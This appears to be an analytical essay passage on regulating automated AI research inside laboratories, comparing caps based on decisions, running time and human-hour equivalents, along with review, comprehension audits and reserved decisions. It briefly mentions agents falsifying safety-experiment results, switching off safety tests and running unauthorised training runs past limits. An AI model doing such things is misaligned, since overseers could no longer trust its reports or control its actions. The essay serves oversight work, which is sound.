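Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. Its first recommendation, which shifts the emphasis from approval to understanding, is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish their safety, even if agents do most of the work. Developers also should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling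 reason to trust those systems.

By this standard, approving a safety-critical change on an agent's advice alone is not enough. The paper describes a form of sabotage in which an agent falsifies the results of a safety experiment. A manager who read only the agent's summary would approve the next step in good faith.

The recommendation is meant to be in place by the time agents automate most research and engineering inside a laboratory. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point where losing its agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. OpenAI recently asked 101 of its research staff to make a similar choice. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months to keep their access to advanced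 coding agents. Giving up colleagues is easier in a hypothetical question than in practice, but the answer suggests that OpenAI may not be far from the threshold. Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds as aids to communication, so crossing this one would not oblige anyone to act.

### Whether review keeps up

Reviewers need time to understand what agents produce, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm them long before any of it is too difficult for an expert. They analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. The rate was far lower still for code from automated fleet accounts.

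Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments because the code needs fewer corrections or because they send their remarks straight to their own agents, so the drop does not prove that they review carelessly. Open-source projects are also only a stand-in for the private code that trains frontier models. Bodkin and colleagues do quote two OpenAI staff members who describe a similar change there, though two people's impressions cannot show how common it is. Daniel Selsam, a researcher, says he barely looks at raw code any more and thinks his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. The other, who posts under the name roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

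Relying on AI may also make people worse reviewers. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Researchers who built a system start with much more knowledge of it, so they may lose less at first, but their knowledge goes out of date as agents rewrite the system.

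None of this evidence measures how often bad work gets through. Chan and colleagues propose that laboratories measure this by checking random samples of agents' past work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how they monitored a training run. For each item, the laboratory would record what kind of human review took place, how much AI helped the reviewer, and any defects found. It would also record how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use.

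These retrospectives could show whether quick approvals should count as human decisions. Suppose a laboratory finds defects in 2 percent of the decisions that people considered at length and in 8 percent of those they approved within a minute. The true effect of quick approval might be larger than this difference, because people probably spend longer on proposals that look risky. But the example laboratory has only 14 quick approvals a month, so it would need most of a year's records to distinguish such a difference from chance.

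Chan and colleagues expect disagreement about what counts as a defect in something as complicated as a scientific paper. They also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. A review that missed a mistake would still look successful if nobody found the mistake later.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, a test that does not require waiting for errors to surface. An independent auditor selects a contribution, studies it, and then questions the people responsible for it. They must explain the work without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

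The contributors need to understand deeply the design, the process they followed and how the code behaves, and to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They don't have to explain the model's internal workings any better than the rest of the field can. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each key aspect.

If the team fails, it must pause development of the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it corrects the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, rolls back the affected releases and adopts further safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful. They cite experimental evidence that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and defer less to automated advice.

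Auditors could examine a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. Suppose the people at the example laboratory understood none of the 14 proposals they approved within a minute. If auditors chose five of the month's 40 decisions at random, they would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 14.

But an audit can only test what people know on the day of the audit meeting. A team might approve a change without reading it in March, hear in April that an auditor has chosen it, and study it for a week. The laboratory would at least have people who understood the change, but their original approval would have been uninformed. A team could also understand a change perfectly and approve it only because a deadline is close.

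The audits would require outsiders with access to staff, and some now have it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. They will initially assess alignment and safeguards, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A comprehension audit consists largely of such a conversation, so Apollo could not freely report a failed one under these terms, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something.

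### Who had the ideas for OpenAI's models

People may understand and approve a decision even if an agent came up with the idea behind it. For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas in two of its recent models had come from. Infobae reports their answers by team.

| Team | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | People had all the main ideas | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights |
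| Post-training and safety monitoring | People had all the main ideas | People had all the main ideas |

The change in pre-training happened between two models that OpenAI released about two months apart. But the evidence comes from a company's interviews with its own staff, who may remember their own part best, and it is hard to say who had an idea that developed over a long exchange. A question about *main* ideas also leaves out anything like the 200 small improvements.

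Researchers still consider themselves better than agents at judging ideas. Some told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and that their output needs close review before anyone scales it up. But one had no confidence that people would stay ahead much longer in generating ideas.

A cap should classify decisions by who makes them rather than by who had the idea. If a researcher hears a suggestion from Codex, tests it for a week and then adopts it, the decision is human, and counting it as autonomous would penalise people for listening to good advice. If an agent puts a human's idea into the recipe without asking anyone, the decision is autonomous. The origin of ideas is more useful as a warning sign, because people who no longer come up with the ideas may later find it harder to judge them.

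### Decisions reserved for people

Another option is to list the decisions that only people may make. OpenAI described roughly this practice in September, saying that people set its research priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. A regulator could require that people decide whether to start a large run or change its recipe, remove any test, loosen any monitor, or extend in any way what a new model can access inside the laboratory.

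A 30 percent share cap would let agents make any 12 of the 40 decisions, including the decision to switch off a safety test. A list of decisions reserved for people would forbid that, however many other decisions people made. A list also needs no denominator, so a laboratory would gain nothing by recording extra human decisions. The two decisions that agents made alone are only 5 percent of the total, but they would still breach the rule if either was on the list.

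Software can enforce part of such a list. If agents' access keys don't allow them to start runs above a certain size, auditors don't have to work out afterwards who launched each run. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that detect agents using large amounts of compute in unintended ways, such as unauthorised training runs. Those tools would help catch agents that got around the limit.

Companies that use agents for research already have to decide what the agents may do. Chan and colleagues suggest recording this systematically in a permission list that states how much human approval, if any, each type of action needs. They warn that practice may differ from the list, because exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be perfunctory. A reserved list therefore needs comprehension audits or something similar as much as a share does.

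Careful approval would take little time at first. If people spent four hours on each of the 40 decisions, that would take 160 hours a month, or 1 percent of the example laboratory's working time. Checking all 7,000 agent tasks for half an hour each would take 22 percent. But if faster research produced ten times as many reserved decisions, careful approval would take 10 percent of working time, and managers would be more tempted to approve each decision within a minute.

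A list may also omit an important new kind of choice that nobody foresaw, or reserve for people decisions that agents would make more reliably. Chan and colleagues note that very reliable AI systems could in principle need less oversight even when the stakes are high. A laboratory could ask to remove a decision from the list on these grounds, but it would need good evidence from a source other than the agents.

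### Measuring and gaming the share

The share of decisions is the hardest percentage to measure of those considered so far. Two honest auditors could disagree about which choices were material and which approvals were human. If 1 percent of the 7,000 tasks that agents closed alone contained an unrecorded consequential choice, there would be 70 more decisions, and the agents' share would be 72 of 110, or 65 percent, even without the quick approvals. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of tracking AI's part in high-stakes decisions as low to moderate, and consider the data highly sensitive because it can reveal a company's strategy.

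With only 40 recorded decisions, an auditor could examine each one closely, which would be impossible with 10,000 tasks. This basis is therefore better suited to finding individual bad decisions than to calculating a percentage, in which each disputed case counts for 2.5 percentage points.

The share is also easy to game. If a manager combined the 14 quick approvals into one package and spent ten minutes on it, the package would count as one human decision. The agents' share would then be 2 of 27 decisions, or 7 percent, even though the manager had spent less than a minute on each proposal. A comprehension audit would make this riskier, because someone would have to be able to explain every important part of the package.

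Decisions are more relevant than tasks or chip time to the risk that people lose control of how successor systems are made. The agents' share of decisions rises as people give up the choices that shape and test the next model, provided that decisions people approve without real review count as the agents'. The share is a much weaker measure of speed. If people carefully made all 40 decisions, the agents' share would be zero, even if agents ran ten times as many experiments between decisions.

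## Human-hour equivalents

A cap on *human-hour equivalents* limits agents' work, measured by the time a skilled person would have needed to do it. Unlike a count of decisions, this measure reflects how much work agents do. Filing five agent jobs under one ticket doesn't change the total, because the jobs would have taken a person just as long. But no person did the work, so someone has to estimate that time.

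### Three kinds of hours

Companies report three different quantities in hours. *Running time* is how long agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. The *human-hour equivalent* is an estimate of the hours of human work needed to produce the same result. *Time saved* is the time people would have spent without the agent, minus the time they spent instructing it and checking its work.

In the weekend search for a better training setting, the agent might run for 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. An engineer might have needed 80 hours to set up and compare the same forty experiments. But without an agent, the researcher would perhaps have spent one eight-hour day trying five settings and then moved on. If writing the request and reading the results took an hour, the agent saved the researcher seven hours.

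The example laboratory's agents ran for 49,600 hours in the month, and the tasks they closed without help would have taken people 7,000 hours. The records do not include time saved, so it can only be estimated roughly. If 27 percent of the 7,000 hours went into work that nobody would otherwise have done, the proportion in Anthropic's study of Claude-assisted work, 5,110 hours remain. If people also spent 15 minutes instructing and checking the agent on each of the 7,000 tasks, that would take 1,750 hours and reduce the saving to 3,360 hours.

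| Quantity | Agents' hours | Total with 16,000 human hours | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 49,600 | 65,600 | 76% |
| Human-hour equivalent | 7,000 | 23,000 | 30% |
| Time saved | 3,360 | 19,360 | 17% |

Under a 30 percent cap, the laboratory would be far over the limit on running time and well below it on time saved. On human-hour equivalents it would be slightly over, with an unrounded share of 30.4 percent. With 16,000 human hours, the cap allows 6,857 hours of agent work, and the laboratory would exceed that by 143 hours. No method of estimating human time is nearly accurate enough to detect such a small excess.

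Running time is so much larger partly because it also includes failed attempts and help with tasks that people closed.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI publishes its agents' running time in *agent-workdays* of eight hours each. In September, OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had still run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* works out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. Many agents run at once, and the total includes the subagents that they start, so the figure does not mean that one agent did three days of a person's work in a day. (The example laboratory has the same ratio, since 3.1 times 16,000 is 49,600.)

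The total running time of one person's agents can exceed 24 hours a day. By June, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's own users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

For October, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up elevenfold from 0.5. Both the August and October figures count eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, but their denominators may differ, because the August figure is per workday of human labour and the October figure is per researcher per day. These are the same only if each researcher works exactly one standard workday on every day counted.

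The difference could be large. October 2026 had 31 days, of which 22 were weekdays. If the 5.7 figure is an average over all 31 days and people worked only on weekdays, it corresponds to 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday. If it covers only weekdays, and researchers worked ten-hour days that the August method would count as 1.25 workdays each, it corresponds to 4.6. Running time clearly rose between August and October, but 3.1 and 5.7 are not comparable enough to measure the rise precisely.

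An hour of running time also counts the same whichever model runs and however many tokens it uses. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost a little over $600 at public prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The cost rose about fourfold, while running time per person did not quite double if the two figures are comparable. Each hour of agent time had probably become more expensive, although a median and an average can grow at different rates. A cap on running time would encourage this shift towards fewer, more intensive hours. If the example laboratory moved its agents to chips that ran them twice as fast, the same work would take 24,800 hours and the agents' share would fall from 76 to 61 percent.

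Long running times do not guarantee useful results either. In the study by AI as Normal Technology, the agents whose two papers were rejected gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for model use. Running time would count all their later hours in full.

### How to estimate a person's time

The most direct method is to time people doing the same task. METR does this to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

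Even when people are timed on a task, the result depends on how one combines their times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the original method used the geometric mean of successful attempts only. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 16 hours and a third gives up after 20. The geometric mean of the two successes is 8 hours (the square root of 4 × 16) and their ordinary average is 10, and neither counts the failed attempt. If ordinary averages were also 25 percent higher for all the example laboratory's agent tasks, the 7,000 hours would become 8,750 and the agents' share would rise from 30 to 35 percent. In its later comparison, METR adjusted for people's lower success rate on hard tasks, where it had the data.

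Long tasks are the hardest to time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In July, METR (2026) described a similar gap in benchmarks of AI research, most of which have either no human result or only a score after 8 or 40 hours of work. A cap would have to cover projects that take people months, and hardly any human work of that length has been timed.

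The tasks METR can time also differ from most laboratory work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than real paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an agent will complete half of the laboratory tasks whose length matches the agent's time horizon.

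Another method is to ask experts how much work an improvement took. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contributors' answer was about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed.

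This rate converts an agent's result into human hours regardless of how the agent reached it. The best agent in METR's test, running on Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, which equals about 24 human hours. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their work counts as zero hours, however long they ran. But METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain, and few other kinds of research have a similar rate. Correctly finding that an idea doesn't work may also take a person weeks, but it would count as zero hours because it produces no gain in speed.

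The third method, asking a language model, is the only one cheap enough to use on thousands of tasks a month. OpenAI uses it to sort its agents' tasks by estimated human time. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind the speedrun improvements, and the result was about 16 hours, which matches the contributors' estimate. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one well-documented public project, and both estimates could be wrong.

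Models may also give their estimates as ranges. If a model rates each of 500 tasks at "four to eight hours", the tasks total between 2,000 and 4,000 hours. At the example laboratory, recording the bottom of the range instead of the top would lower the autonomous total by 2,000 hours, more than a quarter of the month's 7,000.

### Whose time, and for which work

An engineer who built a training system might need half an hour to fix a fault that would take an equally skilled newcomer four hours. METR bases its time horizons on people with relevant skills but no special knowledge of the task, which is reasonable for a test that anyone should be able to repeat. A laboratory's own staff know its systems well. If they would have needed only half the estimated time, the example laboratory's agents did 3,500 hours of work, or 18 percent of the total. If the estimate was instead for insiders, and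 the rule counted the time of newcomers who would take twice as long, the agents did 14,000 hours, or 47 percent.

A rule must also specify whether the imagined person may use AI. People at the example laboratory worked their 16,000 hours with AI tools, while the agents' 7,000 hours are the time a person would need without them. Suppose AI tools make people twice as fast. A consistent comparison would either halve the agents' 7,000 hours or double the people's 16,000. Either way, the agents' share is 18 percent. Without such a correction, the rule overstates the agents' share of the output, and the error grows as AI tools speed people up.

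Much of what agents do is also work that nobody would have paid a person to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it, those 4 hours count as 120. With her other 36 hours, she appears to have done 156 hours of work, or 3.9 times her normal output, although the website may matter little to her research.

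The same could happen at the example laboratory. If agents built ten such websites, each worth 120 human hours, their total would rise from 7,000 to 8,200 hours and their share from 30 to 34 percent. A regulator could exclude work that nobody would have commissioned, but the laboratory would then have an incentive to describe all its agents' new projects that way.

A fair estimate of how long a result would have taken a person must also include the person's failed attempts. In the speedrun, people spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. But an agent's failures may differ from a person's. In the weekend search, the agent tried forty settings, and at two hours each that work would come to 80 human hours. An experienced engineer might have ruled out thirty of the settings in advance and needed only 20 hours, so the value of what the agent found is better described as 20 human hours.

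For a cap on autonomous research, the larger figure is safer, because an agent that runs forty experiments can cause trouble in any of them. It would also penalise wasteful search, since an agent with poor judgement would use more of the allowance than one that found the answer quickly.

A single guess about a very large project can decide the result. The Anthropic engineer's estimate that 800 of Claude's fixes would have taken a person four years amounts to about 7,700 hours of work, at 160 hours a month. If the example laboratory added one such project to its 7,000 hours, its agents' share would rise from 30 to 48 percent. No auditor could check the estimate by having someone do the four years of work.

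### Developers' estimates and METR's trials

People who work with AI can misjudge how long their tasks would have taken without it. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

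This error directly affects human-hour equivalents. Suppose a set of tasks takes 100 hours without AI and 119 hours with it. A developer who spent 119 hours and thinks AI saved 20 percent will conclude that the work would have taken about 149 hours without it (119 divided by 0.8), which is almost 50 percent too high. If the same error had inflated the example laboratory's 7,000 hours, the true figure would be about 4,700 and the agents' share would be 23 percent.

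The result is now historical and describes early-2025 tools that developers used as assistants on large projects they knew well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, finds that even at the time the data were compatible with both large speed-ups and slowdowns, because the effect varied so much.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI slowed developers down, with tasks taking up to 9 percent longer.

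METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore probably left out the people and the work that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains are likely larger than its estimates. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

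Developers also found it hard to record their time when they used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a researcher reads a paper while four agents run, it isn't clear how many of her minutes belong to each task.

Both problems would also affect a regulator who wanted to time people doing agents' tasks. As researchers become less willing to work without AI, and perhaps less practised at it, timed baselines will cost more and come from a less typical group of people. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

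### What surveys add

A survey is much cheaper than a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. Speed meant how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more useful their work was to them, their team or their leadership. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

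METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for many low-value tasks that it speeds up. A human-hour equivalent is closer to the answer about speed. If agents at the example laboratory work on a similar mix of tasks, their 7,000 hours probably contribute less to the next model than 7,000 hours of a person's ordinary work.

The answers may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was not representative. METR suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more soberly than the people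 using the tools.

Surveys inside a laboratory have further problems when the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults:

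- The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40 percent chance had to give the same answer as someone who saw none.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but did not contact the others.
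- Sixteen people are a small sample, and METR's trials had already made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work.

Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had not directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

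Anthropic's survey did not ask for hours, but a survey for a cap could easily have the same faults. Suppose three engineers estimate that an agent's task would take a person 2, 4 and 9 hours, an average of 5. If the laboratory asks only the third engineer to reconsider, and she lowers her estimate to 5, the average falls to 3.7. The laboratory has then cut the hours counted for that task by more than a quarter, even though nobody lied. A fair procedure would recheck low estimates as often as high ones.

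Informal polls are even weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave very little weight to Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated their gains from AI at up to twelvefold, because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

### What staff would give up for agents

OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade for coding agents, without asking about hours. The median answers were 40 percent of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute.

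Converting the headcount answer into hours requires some strong assumptions. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (100 divided by 60), which is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's respondents gave for value. At the example laboratory, the agents would replace 40 people who each work 160 hours a month, or 6,400 hours a month in total.

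That happens to be close to the 7,000 hours in the laboratory's records, but the two figures measure different things. The trade covers everything agents do for a team, including help with work that people direct closely, whereas the 7,000 hours cover only tasks that agents closed alone. The answer also depends on which colleagues a respondent imagines losing. A team of 100 that gave up its 40 least experienced people would lose much less than 40 percent of its output.

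METR's survey included a similar hypothetical question, and the median participant would have given up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests making the choice real by giving some participants a certain chance of losing AI access for a month. A laboratory could do the same with a few teams and compare what they achieved, though a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to slow down any team.

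Hours of labour are not the only input to research. Respondents would give up a smaller fraction of their compute than of their colleagues, which suggests that a given percentage of compute is worth more to a typical team than the same percentage of its people.

### Padding the human total

Hiring people loosens this cap, as it does any cap on a share. Suppose the example laboratory hires 50 supervisors to watch its agents, adding 8,000 hours a month and bringing the human total to 24,000. The agents still do 7,000 hours' worth of work, but their share falls from 30 to 23 percent (7,000 of 31,000). Under a 30 percent cap, the laboratory could then increase its agents' work to about 10,300 hours, nearly 50 percent more than before.

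The new supervisors would have over an hour for each of the 7,000 tasks, enough to read most of them carefully. But the share would fall just as much if they spent the month watching a status screen instead. A laboratory could also hire people with little training for much less than a researcher's salary. If each supervisor costs $8,000 a month, all 50 cost $400,000, a tenth of what the laboratory pays its researchers at $40,000 each.

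A laboratory could raise its total of human hours without hiring anyone. OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes managers and people who build infrastructure, and a laboratory that adopted a similar definition could add 50 existing employees to its count. Researchers are also usually salaried and may not record their hours. If the example laboratory reported that its 100 researchers each worked 200 hours instead of 160, the human total would rise to 20,000 hours and the agents' share would drop to 26 percent.

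A regulator could prevent some of this by fixing a standard working month and counting only people with certain qualifications or duties. Companies already keep some of the necessary records. OpenAI, for example, reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, through hiring and transfers from other work. The regulator could count supervisors' hours only if they were spent on reviews that an auditor can inspect. An absolute cap on agents' human-hour equivalents would leave companies no reason to pad their human hours.

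### Measurability, gaming and risk

Running time is easy to measure from logs if the rule specifies how to treat subagents and agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish. Human-hour equivalents are harder to measure, because two honest auditors using different yardsticks could put the example laboratory's agents at 18 percent and 47 percent, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Auditors could check the estimates by having skilled people redo a random sample of the agents' tasks, but long tasks make this difficult. Suppose 6,900 of the 7,000 tasks would take a person half an hour each and the other 100 would take 35.5 hours each. The 100 long tasks would account for just over half of the 7,000-hour total, but a random sample of 100 tasks has about a 24 percent chance of containing none of them. In that case, the auditors would estimate 3,500 hours and a share of 18 percent. They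 could deliberately include more long tasks, but redoing 20 of those would take 710 hours of skilled work, and they would first have to estimate task lengths to find them.

Bundling tickets gains nothing here, but a laboratory can still manipulate both parts of the fraction. It can choose a rater that gives low estimates or an expert who would work unusually fast, and it can pad the human total. Requiring all laboratories to use the same rater, with fixed instructions written by the regulator, would prevent much of the manipulation of estimates. The rater may still be biased, but the bias would be roughly the same for every laboratory, so trends and comparisons between laboratories would be more reliable than the percentage itself.

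Human-hour equivalents are a better guide to risk than a plain count of tasks because they give more weight to longer work, even if researchers delegate it as a single job. But they measure how much work a task would take a person, not how much depends on it. Switching off a safety test takes a person about a minute, so an agent that did it would add only about a minute to the laboratory's 7,000 hours.

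## How each basis relates to speed and to human oversight

A cap on autonomous research slows AI progress only to the extent that autonomous work contributes to it. That contribution depends on what else research needs, mainly people's work and chips for experiments. Economists describe this with a *production function*, a formula that calculates output from the quantity of each input.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

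Suppose every research project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results, and the two are strict complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for less of the other. If agents take over all the coding, each project still needs 50 human hours, so the same staff can finish at most twice as many projects, however fast the agents are. In general, if agents take over a fraction *a* of the hours that research used to need, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). This limit is about 1.4 if agents take over 30 percent of the hours and 10 if they take over 90 percent.

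This limit fails if tasks can partly replace one another. For example, a laboratory that can produce code with almost no effort might test twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which three to test.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) covers the cases in between. In its model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines (AI and other research equipment) can do a share γ. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. The result depends on γ, on how good the machines are at their tasks, and on how strongly the tasks machines can't do hold back the rest.

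The usual measure of how easily tasks replace one another is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for strict complements, and Jones's model allows any value between 0 and 1. If the machines in his formula become infinitely good at their tasks, research speeds up, compared with people doing everything, by a factor of

(1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks machines can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.75 |
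|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Real machines are far from infinitely good, so Jones also calculates the effect of a small improvement, which depends on the share of research spending that goes to machines. If that share is 20 percent, making the machines 10 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 2 percent. The share shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory moves money to the tasks that still need people. Agents could therefore account for a falling share of spending even as they speed up research, much as the inference share can fall when agents become more efficient.

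Bottlenecks also affect how well different caps limit speed. A cap on the share of tasks on a fixed list that agents may do limits γ. This also limits speed if the tasks are strict complements, but with weaker bottlenecks a laboratory could speed up a great deal by having agents do much more of the permitted tasks.

A cap on human-hour equivalents does not have this gap, because every additional hour's worth of agent work counts toward the cap. Under a cap of *c*, people and agents together do at most 1/(1 − *c*) times the work people do. A 50 percent cap therefore limits the gain to what twice as many people would achieve, however easily tasks replace one another. This assumes that the estimates of human time are right and that AI does not make people's own hours more productive.

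### Labour against compute

Additional labour may not speed up research if experiments are already waiting for chips. The example laboratory has 16,000 human hours and 800,000 chip-hours for experiments, or 50 chip-hours per human hour. Suppose research needs exactly this ratio. The agents add 7,000 hours' worth of work, but this doesn't speed up research because no chips are left for the extra experiments. Capping experiment compute would therefore slow the laboratory immediately, but capping agents would have no effect on its speed.

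Now suppose the laboratory has 1,600,000 chip-hours for experiments. Its people can use only half of them, and agents could double the pace by supplying another 16,000 hours' worth of work. Capping agents at 30 percent of total human-hour equivalents would limit the total to about 22,900 hours, 43 percent more than people would supply alone. That work would need about 1,140,000 chip-hours, so a compute cap above that level would have no further effect.

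A cap works if it limits whichever input is scarce, labour or the compute for experiments. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a laboratory can reduce the effect of either cap by using more of the other input. Under a labour cap, people could run broad searches instead of planning each experiment carefully. Under a compute cap, agents could put more work into designing small experiments that are as informative as large ones.

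In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements at frontier AI companies. They fitted two versions of a production function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were close substitutes in the basic version, but complements in the version that accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with frontier models.

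The adjustment can reverse the result because more chips do not always mean more experiments. If a laboratory's research compute grows tenfold, but a realistic test of an idea also needs ten times as much, the laboratory can run no more tests than before. Data from four companies are too few to show which version is right, so a regulator could not rely on these estimates to choose between a labour cap and a compute cap. (Whitfill has since co-written a note for METR on whether AI's contribution to AI research could make acceleration self-sustaining.)

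A rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lies between the extremes. It multiplies the increase in labour, raised to the power 0.55, by the increase in compute, raised to the power 0.45. Doubling labour speeds up research by about 46 percent, and doubling compute by about 37 percent. Under this formula, either cap would slow progress but not stop it. If compute keeps tripling every year, a laboratory with no growth in labour would still increase its combined research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

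### From eight times the code to faster research

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used production functions to interpret Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He wanted to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI increases everything a researcher produces. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with an uplift of four, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to have its technical staff work four times as fast without them.

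Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In the simplest model, where σ is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It stays close to that for other values of σ:

| Elasticity σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
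| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers with fast coding tools shift their time to the other work. Writing eight times as much code would then require AI to have made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of the day coding, so part of the extra code comes from that added time and the implied speed-up is smaller. The two effects almost cancel at an increase of about 7.4 times.

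Under strict complements, automating half of the old hours could at most double the output of both code and research, which doesn't fit the eightfold increase in code. If Kwa's assumptions hold, the limit of 1/(1 − *a*) is therefore too low for Anthropic.

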